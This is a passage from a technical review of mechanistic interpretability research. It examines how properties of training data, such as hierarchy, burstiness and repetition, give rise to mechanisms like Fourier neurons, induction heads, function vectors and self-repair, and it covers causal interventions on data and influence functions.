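Which group a neuron joins depends on its random starting weights, not on the data. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each neuron starts with a small random amount of every frequency. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out large and with its input and output phases nearly aligned, since these advantages compound. The presence of neurons that carry frequency 3 can therefore be a finding about the task, but whether neuron 17 is one of them is specific to one random start. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations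 for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same specialisation when the two inputs have separate weights, with the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases.

Even the specialisation isn't guaranteed for every neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a single ReLU neuron trained alone. From some starting weights, the neuron permanently stops activating. From others, it stays active for only one pair of numbers, which it memorises. In the simplest cases, its weights end up spread equally over all the frequencies. These starting weights have a positive probability, so the waves don't follow from the data and gradient descent alone. The proof doesn't cover the optimiser used in the larger experiments, and a lone neuron can't solve the task.

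The circle of numbers also has a different cause from the circle of months. Numbers in the addition data don't tend to occur with their neighbours, so correlation can't explain the circle. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the number directions hold *values* the calculation needs, the sines and cosines, whereas the month directions record the *presence* of a word. In their addition network, keeping only the value directions of the embedding preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them left 3%. Similar pictures of activations can therefore have different explanations, and telling them apart requires checking the data for correlations.

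### Neuron, direction or group?

In the addition network, the right unit of analysis depends on the claim. A single neuron can show which frequency a part of the network handles, at least for the 85% of neurons that fit one frequency. But explaining what computes cos(w(a + b)) requires a group of neurons. At k = 14, the group has 44 neurons, whose unwanted terms cancel only when their outputs are added together. The output weights read a direction from the group, which is a weighted sum over its neurons.

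In the residual stream there is usually no reason to prefer one coordinate to another, so a direction is the natural unit to study. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find these directions when they aren't known in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides up the weights instead of the activations. It treats each column of W in the toy model as a separate mechanism, because the network uses that column only when its feature is active. The pentagon then has five mechanisms, although its hidden layer has only two dimensions.

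The connections between features can be meaningless even when the features themselves are right. In the pentagon, the features are independent, but WᵀW read as a circuit diagram shows each one exciting two others and suppressing the remaining two. All twenty of these connections are side effects of packing the features into two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its output on one example.

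The toy model shows that superposition can mix features within a neuron, but researchers now dispute whether this is why neurons in large networks look mixed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), revisited InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the original evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. Sparse features in the data therefore can't by themselves explain the difference.

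The answer also depends on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add in language models and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" for both.

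## Which mechanisms depend on hierarchical structure in the data?

The processes so far build a sequence one token at a time. Natural language also has nested parts, such as a clause inside another clause. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* produces nesting by repeatedly replacing symbols. Here is one with three rules:

S → a S a, with probability 0.4

S → b S b, with probability 0.4

S → c, with probability 0.2

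The program starts with `S`. The first rule turns it into `a S a`, the second turns that into `a b S b a`, and the third produces the finished sequence, `a b c b a`. `S` is a *non-terminal*, a symbol the program uses but which never appears in the finished sequence. The *parse tree* records which symbol produced which. Here its root is the first `S`, whose three children are `a`, `S` and `a`.

An *n-gram model* predicts the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones. After a b c b, the next token must be a, and after b b c b, it must be b. A model that uses only the last two tokens gets the same input, c b, in both cases. Its best prediction is 0.4 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.2 for the end of the sequence. A longer window helps only up to a certain nesting depth, because dependencies in such grammars can span unbounded distances (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical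 Languages*, 2025). To predict well at every depth, a network has to determine which rules are still unfinished.

### Reading the parse tree from a network

In this grammar, the tokens make the tree obvious. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) deliberately used grammars in which the tree is not obvious from the tokens. In one, the symbol 7 can become 2 2 1, 8 can become 1 2 or 3 3 1, and 9 can become 3 3. The tokens 3 3 1 2 could therefore be a 9 followed by an 8, or an 8 followed by the start of a 7.

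The textbook way to resolve this is *dynamic programming*. The algorithm finds which symbols could have produced each short stretch of tokens, stores the results, and combines them to do the same for longer stretches. For example, the grammar also lets 12 become 9 8. If 3 3 can come from 9 and 1 2 can come from 8, then the four tokens 3 3 1 2 can come from 12.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture, and variants of it, on sequences of a few hundred tokens from seven-level grammars. The sequences contained no non-terminals, but a linear probe on the last layer recovered the non-terminals above each token in the parse tree. On the hardest grammar, the probe's accuracy was 93–100%, depending on the level, for a network whose attention uses relative positions, and 45–71% for a network with random weights.

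This probe could combine activations from all positions. It needs them at the start of a phrase because the tree may depend on later tokens. At the last token of a phrase, the activations at that position and its immediate neighbours were enough. A dynamic program that reads from left to right could also store its answers at the last token of a phrase.

The attention patterns are also consistent with this. To recognise the 12 at the fourth token, a network has to combine the 8 that just ended with the 9 that ended at the second token. It could do this by attending from the end of one phrase to the end of the adjacent one. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the remaining attention favoured these pairs.

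But one of their own comparisons suggests that this pattern isn't necessary. They trained a somewhat wider network whose heads always average over fixed windows of past tokens, so its attention can't respond to phrase endings. Probes recovered the non-terminals from it just as accurately. On the hardest grammar, its KL divergence from the correct predictions was 0.0011, compared with 0.0046 for the original GPT-2 design and 0.0004 for the version with relative positions. Attention that responds to content therefore seems to improve the predictions, but probes can recover the tree without it. Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim to identify a specific algorithm, since there are exponentially many ways to carry out the same dynamic program.

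*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can keep different non-terminals linearly separable. How ordinary training produces such a network is an open question.

### Cutting the tree at a chosen level

One can test whether a mechanism depends on the tree by changing the tree and retraining the model. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated 16-token sequences from a tree with four levels of branching, in which every symbol produces a pair of symbols. They could cut the tree at any level by drawing each symbol there independently given the root, with the same probabilities as in the full tree. They left everything below the cut unchanged. Given the root, the tokens are then correlated only within blocks of eight, four or two, or not at all, depending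 on the level of the cut.

The group trained four-layer transformers to fill in a masked token. Attention was nearly uniform when they cut the tree at the bottom, focused on neighbouring tokens when they left one level below the cut, and spread over larger blocks when they left more. In networks trained on the full tree, each layer combined larger blocks than the layer before it. Probes on layer n recovered the symbols up to about n levels above a token and did worse on higher ones. This resembles belief propagation, the exact inference algorithm for such trees, which combines pairs of symbols as it moves up the tree.

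This is good evidence that the attention patterns depend on how much of the tree remains. It is weaker evidence that they depend on nesting itself, because cutting the tree also shortens the distance over which tokens are correlated. A process without a tree but with the same correlations might produce similar blocks.

During training, the networks learned the short-range correlations first and the higher levels later. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, seem to have found the opposite order. In their grammar, broad word categories split into subcategories that have to match. The embeddings separated into the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

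The two results are compatible because "hierarchy" means something different in each. Wang and colleagues nested categories within categories, in strings of only five tokens. Learning the broad category of the last word removes at least 2 bits of uncertainty about it, and each further split removes only 1 more. In the tree data, short-range correlations are stronger than long-range ones. In both cases, the networks may have first learned whatever reduced the loss most.

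### A global and a local hidden variable

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych argue that hierarchy in the data explains why language models develop induction heads, function vectors and self-repair.

A *function vector* is an activation that summarises the task shown by the examples in a prompt. If the examples pair words with their opposites, adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model produce an opposite. In *self-repair*, also called the Hydra effect, later components compensate for an ablated component by contributing more to the correct answer.

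The group tested the claim with two artificial processes. In the hierarchical one, each sequence has 16 segments of eight tokens. The program first draws one of four values for a global variable that applies to the whole sequence. It then draws one of 16 values for each segment's local variable, and each global value favours its own subset of these. A segment's first six tokens depend only on its local variable. The seventh is always the same cue. The eighth, the *query token*, depends on both variables, with a weight of 0.8 on the global variable and 0.2 on the local.

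To predict a query token well, a network must combine evidence from the token's own segment with evidence about the global variable from earlier segments. The flat process keeps the segments, the vocabulary and the local variables but has no global variable. It draws each query token from the average of the distributions for the four global values.

Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, one network of each pair on each process, and computed three scores:

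- For induction heads, they showed the network random tokens in which one token occurs twice. The score is the attention from the second occurrence to the token just after the first.
- For function vectors, they took a layer's attention output at the end of the first 15 segments and added it to the residual stream while the network read the last segment alone. The score is the resulting increase in the logit of the correct query token.
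- For self-repair, they set one attention head's output to zero and measured how much a later layer's score for the correct token rose.

Each of the three reported scores is the highest among the heads or layers. All three were consistently higher in the networks trained on hierarchical data and near zero in the others. The effect sizes ranged from *d* = 1.82, for self-repair at the end of training, to *d* = 4.46, for function vectors averaged over training. *d* is the mean difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so a large value means that the difference was consistent across pairs, not necessarily that it was big.

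Self-repair was much less clear when the group ablated whole layers instead of single heads, and it was significant at the 5% level only before correcting for the number of tests. They suggest that the effects of removing several heads at once partly cancel.

The problem with this experiment is that the flat process removes more than a level of hierarchy. According to the paper, it also makes inference across segments impossible. The function-vector score measures whether information from earlier segments helps with the last one. The flat process provides no such information, so a score near zero follows from the experiment's design.

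The induction result has a similar explanation. Every query token comes right after the same cue, and in the hierarchical process all the query tokens in a sequence depend mainly on the same global value. A network can therefore predict the next query token better by looking up what followed earlier cues, which is what a statistical induction head does. In the flat process, most of the query distribution is the same in every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights and gains nothing from the lookup.

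### Why separate evidence might favour redundant components

The theoretical argument for self-repair starts from Bayes' rule. Given the global value *z*, the segments are independent, so the evidence from them adds up:

log P(z | all segments) = log P(z) + Σ e_i(z) − log P(all segments),

where e_i(z) is the log-probability of segment *i*'s tokens if the global value is *z*. A network could assign different segments to different components, each producing its own estimate of the same variable. If one component is missing, the others still carry much of the information.

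This addition doesn't require local variables. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias add up in the same way. If the argument is right, redundant components should also appear on data with just one hidden variable and no hierarchy.

The group needs two further assumptions to get from additive evidence to compensating components. First, it assumes that the gradients for different pieces of evidence are nearly perpendicular, so learning to use one piece hardly disturbs the others. The group infers from this that components will specialise. Second, it assumes that the readout is concave along the directions of the redundant estimates, so each further estimate raises the correct token's score by less.

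They derive from these assumptions that ablating one of the specialised components does not lower the correct token's score on average. Diminishing returns alone would not imply this. Suppose two components each contribute 1 and the score is the square root of the total. Removing one still lowers the score from 1.41 to 1, though this is less than the drop from 1 to 0 if the other component were already absent.

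To close this gap, the proof assumes that the ablated component's contribution averages to zero given the global variable and the other contributions. Such a contribution is noise, and noise lowers the average of a concave function. But a component that estimates the global variable should push the output in a direction that depends on that variable, so its average contribution can't be zero for every value of the variable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the useful but redundant components it is meant to explain.

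The empirical check of the first assumption is also weak. The assumption limits the similarity between every pair of gradients, but the group reports the smallest similarity among all pairs of the 48 attention heads, which a single dissimilar pair can make small. The second assumption held on average in both sets of networks, and the curvature was even more negative in the flat ones. Because the flat networks showed no self-repair, the paper concludes that the two assumptions are not sufficient for it and that hierarchy is also needed.

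Normalisation can also cause self-repair, because it scales up every remaining contribution if removing a component makes the residual stream smaller. Rohweder and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes part of self-repair to this rescaling, which would not require any particular structure in the data.

### Grammar data, n-gram data and a language model

The group then compared larger networks, with 17 million parameters and 16 layers, trained on 10 billion tokens. One learned from n-gram data and another from documents generated by a grammar that builds them out of sections, paragraphs and sentences. The group used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on natural text, as a reference.

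In the network trained on the grammar, attention typical of induction heads rose sharply after about 6,000 steps, much as in OLMo-1B. Function vectors strengthened at about the same time. The network also showed more self-repair than OLMo-1B. The n-gram network developed none of the three.

Two of these comparisons rest on less evidence than they seem to. To save computation, the researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, and they report none for the n-gram network because it had no in-context learning. For self-repair, they used only the layer-level score, which had given the weak result in the small networks.

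They also tested whether the network trained on the grammar represents parse trees. Their *structural probe* learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two tokens' activations approximates the number of links between them in the parse tree. Connecting all the tokens with the smallest total distance gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of its links that are correct. The score reached about 0.9 in layers 5 to 10. The network learned which tokens may come next in about 4,000 training steps, and the score rose well after that.

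Even so, the network may not use this tree. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found that ablating such tree information had little effect in networks trained on nested brackets.

The n-gram data are a poor control for the same reason as the flat process. After any history *h*, the probability of token number *t* is proportional to

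1/(t + 1)^α,

where only the exponent α depends on *h*. The most likely token is therefore always the same one. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, its probability is 0.61 when α is 2 and 0.23 when α is 1.2, the lowest value allowed. These probabilities also stay the same throughout the corpus, so what followed a history earlier in a sequence adds almost nothing to what the network can learn once and store.

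For each document in the grammar data, the program shuffles which subjects, verbs and objects are common, so a network has to infer from the context which ones are common in the current document. The other dataset has nothing document-specific to infer, so the two datasets differ in this as well as in nesting.

### Is hierarchy necessary?

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that induction heads depend on hierarchical structure in the data, but Edelman and colleagues obtained them from Markov chains that were drawn anew for each sequence and have no grammar. These chains are not hierarchical by Rohweder and colleagues' definition, which requires both a global and a local variable. Each chain's transition probabilities could be considered a global hidden variable, but the chains have no local one. If a single variable shared by the whole sequence counted as hierarchy, the claim would only mean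 that networks learn to use context when it is informative.

Experiments on repetition point the same way. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated data from the word-pair statistics of web text, with no grammar, and controlled two properties of the repeats. *Frequency* is how often a token A returns after an earlier A B. *Reliability* is how often B then follows again. They trained 60 two-layer networks with different combinations, and induction heads formed when both were high enough. The boundary they fitted is

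reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 10%, repeats have to be about 37% reliable, and at 1%, about 89%.

In a further experiment with fully artificial transition probabilities, repetition alone did not produce induction heads. By the group's main measure, none formed when the process drew each token independently of the one before, even when repeats were most frequent and reliable. Word categories and a natural-looking distribution of word frequencies mattered only near the boundary between conditions where induction heads formed and conditions where they did not.

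In natural text, too, more than the number of repeats matters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that training examples chosen for their estimated influence on induction heads had more effect than other examples given the same repeated word pairs and triples.

Rohweder and colleagues' n-gram data also contain many repeats. With α at 2, two tokens drawn after the same history match 40% of the time. But those repeats only reflect fixed probabilities. Induction heads seem to depend on whether an earlier occurrence helps to predict the next token beyond what the network can store in its weights.

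| Training data | Nested structure or hidden levels | Something to infer that lasts through the sequence | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Markov chain for each sequence | No | Transition probabilities | Yes |
| Web word pairs with frequent, reliable repeats | No | Which token follows which | Yes |
| Segments with a global variable | Yes | The global value | Yes |
| Segments without a global variable | No | Nothing | No |
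| Grammar with word frequencies specific to each document | Yes | The document's common words | Yes |
| n-grams with fixed probabilities | No | Almost nothing | No |

*Induction heads in experiments with and without hierarchy.*

Induction heads match the third column in every row of the table, but they don't match hierarchy in the first two rows. The table lacks a case with nested structure but nothing lasting to infer. Rohweder and colleagues could create one by giving every document in their grammar the same word frequencies. They could also shuffle the token IDs of the n-gram process separately for each document, which would add something to infer without adding a grammar.

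*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic control by fitting tree-shaped n-gram models to children's stories and using them to generate data. The researcher sets context length and model capacity separately. With contexts of up to about eight tokens, these models predicted the stories about as well as large transformers given the same context.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on function vectors in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They trained three-layer transformers on prompts that each contained examples of one hidden linear function, with no grammar and no local variables. They then copied an activation from a prompt with examples into one without any. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The network had therefore stored much of the task in that activation, although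 it still predicted somewhat better when it could see the examples. But they found no evidence of such a vector when they put an extra token between each input and its output, as studies of large language models do.

A shared hidden task can therefore produce something like a function vector, at least weakly, without a hierarchy. Self-repair's dependence on hierarchy is the least certain of the three. A network that gains nothing from earlier segments may leave later layers little to repair, so the near-zero scores on flat data could be due to the lack of hierarchy or to the lack of anything to infer. Training on sequences of coin tosses, where each sequence has its own unknown bias, would separate these explanations, because every toss is independent evidence about that bias and there is no second level.

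## How can one show that a property of the data caused a mechanism?

The hierarchical and flat processes differed in more than hierarchy, so comparing the networks trained on them could not show which difference produced the induction heads. Any comparison between networks trained on different data can have this problem. Writing down what depends on what makes it easier to deal with.

The process generates the dataset, which affects the trained weights, which in turn affect the measurement. A measurement of prediction error also depends directly on the process, which sets the standard for judging predictions. A property of the dataset can therefore correlate with the measurement because it changed the weights, or because some feature of the process affects both the property and the measurement.

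### Selecting datasets and changing them

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the number of b's in a corpus affects a network's error. The corpus comes from a process that emits a's and b's and stops after each token with a fixed probability. Lowering that probability makes the strings longer, so the corpus contains more b's, but it may also make the process harder to learn.

Suppose half of the researcher's processes have short strings and half have long ones. The average error is 0.1 for short-string processes and 0.3 for long-string ones, regardless of how many b's the corpus contains, so the true effect of the b's is zero. Few b's appear in 80% of the corpora from short-string processes and in 20% of those from long-string processes.

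*Conditioning* on a property means selecting the datasets that happen to have it. Short-string processes produced 80% of the corpora with few b's, so the average error for these corpora is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. The average error for corpora with many b's is 0.26, so more b's appear to nearly double the error.

*Intervening* on a property means changing how each process generates its data so that every dataset has the property. The researcher makes all the processes produce corpora with few b's, and then corpora with many. Half the corpora still come from each kind of process, so the average error is 0.20 both times.

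If e(A) is the average error for process A when the data have the property, the two calculations are

conditioning: Σ P(A | property) · e(A),

intervening: Σ P(A) · e(A),

where both sums run over all the processes. The only difference is the mix of processes.

### Fixing how often something occurs

Intervening requires making a process produce a corpus with, say, exactly 50 b's. One could generate corpora until one has the right count, but the chance of success falls exponentially as the target moves away from the usual count. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues introduced a sampler that avoids this trial and error. For every state of an automaton, it first calculates the probability that the rest of the string will contain the chosen transitions exactly 0 times, once, twice and so on.

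Suppose a process emits a with probability 0.45, emits b with probability 0.45 and stops with probability 0.1. The probability that no further b appears is 0.1/0.55 = 2/11, and each additional b multiplies this by 9/11. To generate a string with exactly one b, the sampler weights each next step by the probability that the finished string will then contain exactly one b. Before the b appears, it chooses a with probability 0.45 and b with probability 0.55, and it never stops. After the b, it chooses a with probability 0.45 and stops with probability 0.55. The resulting strings have the same relative frequencies as one-b strings from the original process.

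For a whole corpus, the sampler first divides the required total among the strings, again using the probabilities the process implies, and then generates each string. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than generating corpora and discarding the unsuitable ones. In a variant, they fix how many strings contain the chosen transition at least once.

This method breaks the link between the count and the choice of process, but other properties of the corpus can still change with the count. In the example, strings with exactly one b average 2.6 tokens, and strings with exactly nine average 17.2. If the error falls as the number of b's rises, longer training strings may be part of the reason. A sampler that also counted all tokens could hold the length fixed.

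### What the intervention changed

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared conditioning and intervening in three experiments.

| Automata | Used without intervention | Used with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A small hand-designed automaton with varying probabilities | 200 | 80 |
| Random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols | 952 | 97 |
| One random 40-state automaton with varying probabilities | 400 | 10 |

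*The three experiments. Each automaton in the middle column supplied one corpus, while those on the right could supply several with different counts.*

The networks were transformers and LSTMs trained on corpora of 500 or 2,000 strings. At each position, they learned from the full set of correct probabilities instead of just the next symbol, which makes better use of small corpora. The measure was the part of the KL divergence that came from the chosen state or symbol.

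The 50-state automata gave the clearest result. When the group fixed the number of times a symbol occurred, the error on that symbol fell as the number grew. Without intervention, the error rose with the number of occurrences, peaked near 250 and then fell, which misleadingly suggests that a few more examples make a network worse. They explain the rise much as in the invented example, by noting that ordinary sampling rarely produces such low counts and that the automata that do produce them are easier to learn.

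The two methods can disagree even when the automata have the same structure. In the 40-state experiment, every automaton had the same states and transitions and only the probabilities varied, but the methods disagreed at most of the states examined. At three of them, the gap approached or exceeded a factor of ten when occurrences were rare.

In the hand-designed automaton, the first token determines the task. An a starts a string of a's, and a b starts a string that must contain an odd number of b's. Transformers have trouble with the second task, called PARITY. A single probability sets how often each task appears, but changing it also changes the average string length. If a string stops with probability 0.1 wherever it is allowed to end, and a and b are otherwise equally likely in PARITY strings, strings of a's average 10 tokens and PARITY strings average 19. Raising PARITY's share from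 10% to 50% then raises the overall average from 10.9 to 14.5.

With the counts fixed, the LSTM's error in the state for an odd number of b's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's as the number of examples grew, while the transformer's error levelled off. A shortage of PARITY examples therefore does not explain the transformer's difficulty well, at least in this range. The group tested only one size of each network and presents the comparison as an illustration of the method. The intervention curves also come from fewer automata than the other curves, so part of the gap between the two sets could reflect the choice of automata.

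### If the outcome is a component

This study measured prediction error and did not examine the networks' internals. The same design could test whether a data property causes a mechanism such as an induction head to form, using a head's score as the outcome, but it would need some changes.

Scoring a head requires test inputs, but not correct predictions as a standard. If the researcher tests each network on sequences from its own training process, two identical heads can get different scores, so all the networks should get the same test sequences.

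Researchers also have to match heads across training runs. Swapping all the weights of heads 2 and 5 in the same layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so the random initialization can determine which one becomes the induction head. Averaging scores by head number over many runs would make one strong head in each network look like several weak ones. Researchers can instead pair the heads whose attention patterns are most similar on the same inputs.

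A simpler measure is the highest score in each network, which Aoyama and colleagues used in their experiments on word pairs. However, a maximum can be high by chance, and it doesn't distinguish one strong head from three. To account for chance, they simulated random attention. With a context of four tokens, a head has to give the right token 72% of its attention to beat chance at the 1% level, compared with 16% for a context of 16 tokens.

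In the experiment with the hand-designed automaton, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained ten networks of each type on every corpus and kept the best one. This is reasonable for comparing architectures, but it would be a mistake in a study of whether a head forms, because a head that appears in one run out of ten would count the same as one that always appears.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a head forms in all three runs with the property and in none of three without it. If the property made no difference, three successes among six runs would split this way one time in 20. With five runs per condition, the equivalent split would occur one time in 252. Distinguishing a formation rate of 90% from one of 60% takes many more runs, about 32 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The runs should use new corpora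 as well as new random starts, and also new processes if the claim covers more than one.

The property may affect whether the head forms, when it forms or how strong it becomes. A single score at the end of training can't distinguish these effects. If training stops too early, a delayed head looks like one that never forms, so the researcher has to measure the score throughout training.

### Burstiness and rare classes

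Experiments that varied one data property at a time predate this framework. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character for the network to label. The labels never changed during training, so a network could memorise them. It could also copy the label from the context if the same class of character had already appeared there. To find out which it did, the group tested it on new characters with newly assigned labels, which it could label only by copying, and on familiar characters missing from the context, which it could label only from memory.

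They varied the share of *bursty* sequences, in which the class of the last character appears three times in the context. More burstiness led to more in-context learning and less memorisation. With 90% of the sequences bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of classes. It also became stronger when each class had several possible labels, or when the characters within a class varied more.

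More classes also mean fewer examples of each. Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of examples per class. The network trained on 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorise them, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. To go beyond 1,600 classes, they rotated and mirrored the characters. Some characters look the same afterwards, so one image could have several labels. Such ambiguity also encourages in-context learning, and the group acknowledges that it may have contributed.

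The results above concern behaviour. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplified the task enough to identify the circuit. It replaced the characters with random vectors grouped around class centres, and used a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Because each layer had only one head, heads did not need to be matched across runs, and six random starts gave very similar results. The data properties had the same effects as before, and in-context learning appeared abruptly, together with an induction head.

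Reddy proposes that there is a race between memorisation and the induction head. Whichever succeeds first removes most of the loss, and the other then stops improving. More classes and more variation within them slow memorisation, while more copies in the context speed up learning of the induction head. If a few classes are very common and most are rare, the network can memorise the common ones while the loss on the rare ones still drives it to learn the induction head.

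On this account, having many classes causes the induction head to form, but only by delaying the alternative. The head doesn't represent or use the number of classes. A data property can therefore cause a component to form even if the component's function has no obvious connection to that property.

Reddy also tested whether an early stage of training was necessary for a later one. Before the abrupt improvement, the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, and it increasingly attended to labels in general. This could have been a first step towards the induction head, so Reddy took a reduced model with three attention parameters and fixed the one for general attention to labels at zero. The abrupt transition still occurred, so in this model it did not depend on the earlier attention to labels.

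Reddy's network always ended up memorising when some of the sequences were not bursty, whereas the networks of Chan and colleagues could learn in context even when 10% were not. This difference may be partly due to how long the networks were trained, because Chan and colleagues also found that in-context learning sometimes faded with further training.

### Separating timing from strength

Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest induction score as two-layer networks trained on web text, then fitted three straight segments to the curve. The first bend marks when the induction head emerges, and the slope after it shows how fast the head gets stronger.

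Whether a head emerges "earlier" can depend on how one measures time. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the head emerged after about 3,200 updates when each update used 16 sequences, and after about 970 when it used 128. In tokens, the order is reversed: about 53 million for the small batches and 127 million for the large ones. These numbers varied little between random starts. The group's formula for the number of updates is

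U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the context length. Its predictions closely matched the observed emergence points for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The estimated time of emergence also depends on how emergence is defined. For the Pythia language models, the formula puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (2026) reports about 6 billion tokens for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. It seems to date formation to the point when the circuit reaches its full size, which would explain at least part of the gap.

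Longer contexts made the head emerge after fewer updates and strengthen faster, and no head formed with 16 tokens or fewer. But longer contexts also contain more repeated word pairs. To separate the two, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size and context length and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the head strengthen faster. Its correlation with when the head emerged was −0.64, which was not significant, but there were only a few conditions, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

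This experiment also used conditioning. The group selected natural passages with and without repeats to avoid damaging the text by editing it, so the two kinds of passage may also have differed in genre or subject.

Their 60 networks trained on generated word pairs come closer to an intervention, because the program set the frequency and reliability of the repeats. The total number of repeats alone did not determine whether induction heads formed. They formed when frequency was 10% and reliability 50%, but not when frequency was 50% and reliability 10%, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs.

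### Properties that change together

Some properties cannot be varied alone. Aoyama and colleagues drew tokens independently, but imposing reliable repeats made the tokens dependent again. The networks trained on these data had no induction heads by the group's main measure, the attention score. Some of the networks nevertheless behaved as though they had them by two other measures, the contribution of individual heads to the correct logit and the accuracy of the network's predictions. The group can't explain the disagreement, so these networks are only weak evidence that induction heads require dependence between neighbouring tokens.

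If several properties change together, studies can disagree even about the direction of an effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that experiments might disagree about this because context length has opposing effects, and their relative strength depends on the task. A longer context gives the network more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs, both of which help induction heads form, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find.

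Such comparisons are even harder with existing language models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form*, the induction circuit formed after about 6 billion tokens in a model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and after 20–23 billion in two models trained on a different collection. Repetition could explain the difference, since Aoyama and colleagues found more repeated pairs in the Pile than in three other collections, but the models also come from different families and may differ in architecture and training settings.

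One remedy is a *matched control process*, a second process with similar surface statistics that lacks the property under test. A control can rarely match everything else, so a researcher can use several that each remove the property but disturb something different. For example, one might change string length and another token frequencies. If the head disappears in both cases, neither side effect is a likely explanation on its own.

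### Combinations and substitutes

Varying one property at a time can miss its effect. In Chan and colleagues' task, raising burstiness with too few classes would produce little in-context learning, and so would raising the number of classes without burstiness. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might conclude that the property they varied doesn't matter.

The size of one property's effect can also depend on the data's other properties. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial data, word categories mattered only when repeats were barely frequent and reliable enough for induction heads to form. An experiment could therefore make word categories look decisive or irrelevant, depending on how frequent and reliable the repeats are.

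The opposite problem arises when one property can substitute for another. In Reddy's account, many classes and high variation within classes both slow memorisation. If the data have both, removing one may leave the induction head in place, because the other still slows memorisation enough for the head to form. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the removed property had no influence, just as ablating one of two redundant heads can make it look unimportant. Adding each property separately to data that have neither would reveal its effect.

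Either of two quite different changes to the data can also cause an induction head, so neither is necessary. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that sequences drawn from fixed word-pair probabilities often lack consistent repeats, which prevents induction heads from emerging. Adding a few trigger tokens that are always followed by a particular output token lets a two-layer transformer learn the circuit. Drawing a new Markov chain for every sequence, as Edelman and colleagues did, works without trigger tokens.

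A researcher has to test the properties together to detect both combinations and substitutes. Five properties with two settings each give 32 combinations of settings, and ten runs of each require 320 trained networks. Training that many is manageable for two-layer transformers but not for large language models.

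## Can a component be traced to its training data without retraining for every change?

Retraining a language model once for each document in its corpus is infeasible. Two families of methods instead use a single trained network to try to predict the effect of a small change in its training data. Influence functions use gradients, and susceptibilities use random samples of slightly altered weights.

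### The influence of one example

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Now add ε times the loss of one example *z* to that average. The minimum moves by a small amount Δθ, and the total gradient at the new minimum is again zero:

H·Δθ + ε·∇L(z) ≈ 0.

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average loss. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by the gradient of a measurement *f* gives the *influence* of *z* on *f*, which is the change in *f* per unit of ε:

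I(z, f) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The example's negative gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the weights. Multiplying this by the inverse curvature gives the change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The dot product of that change with the gradient of *f* gives the change in the measurement.

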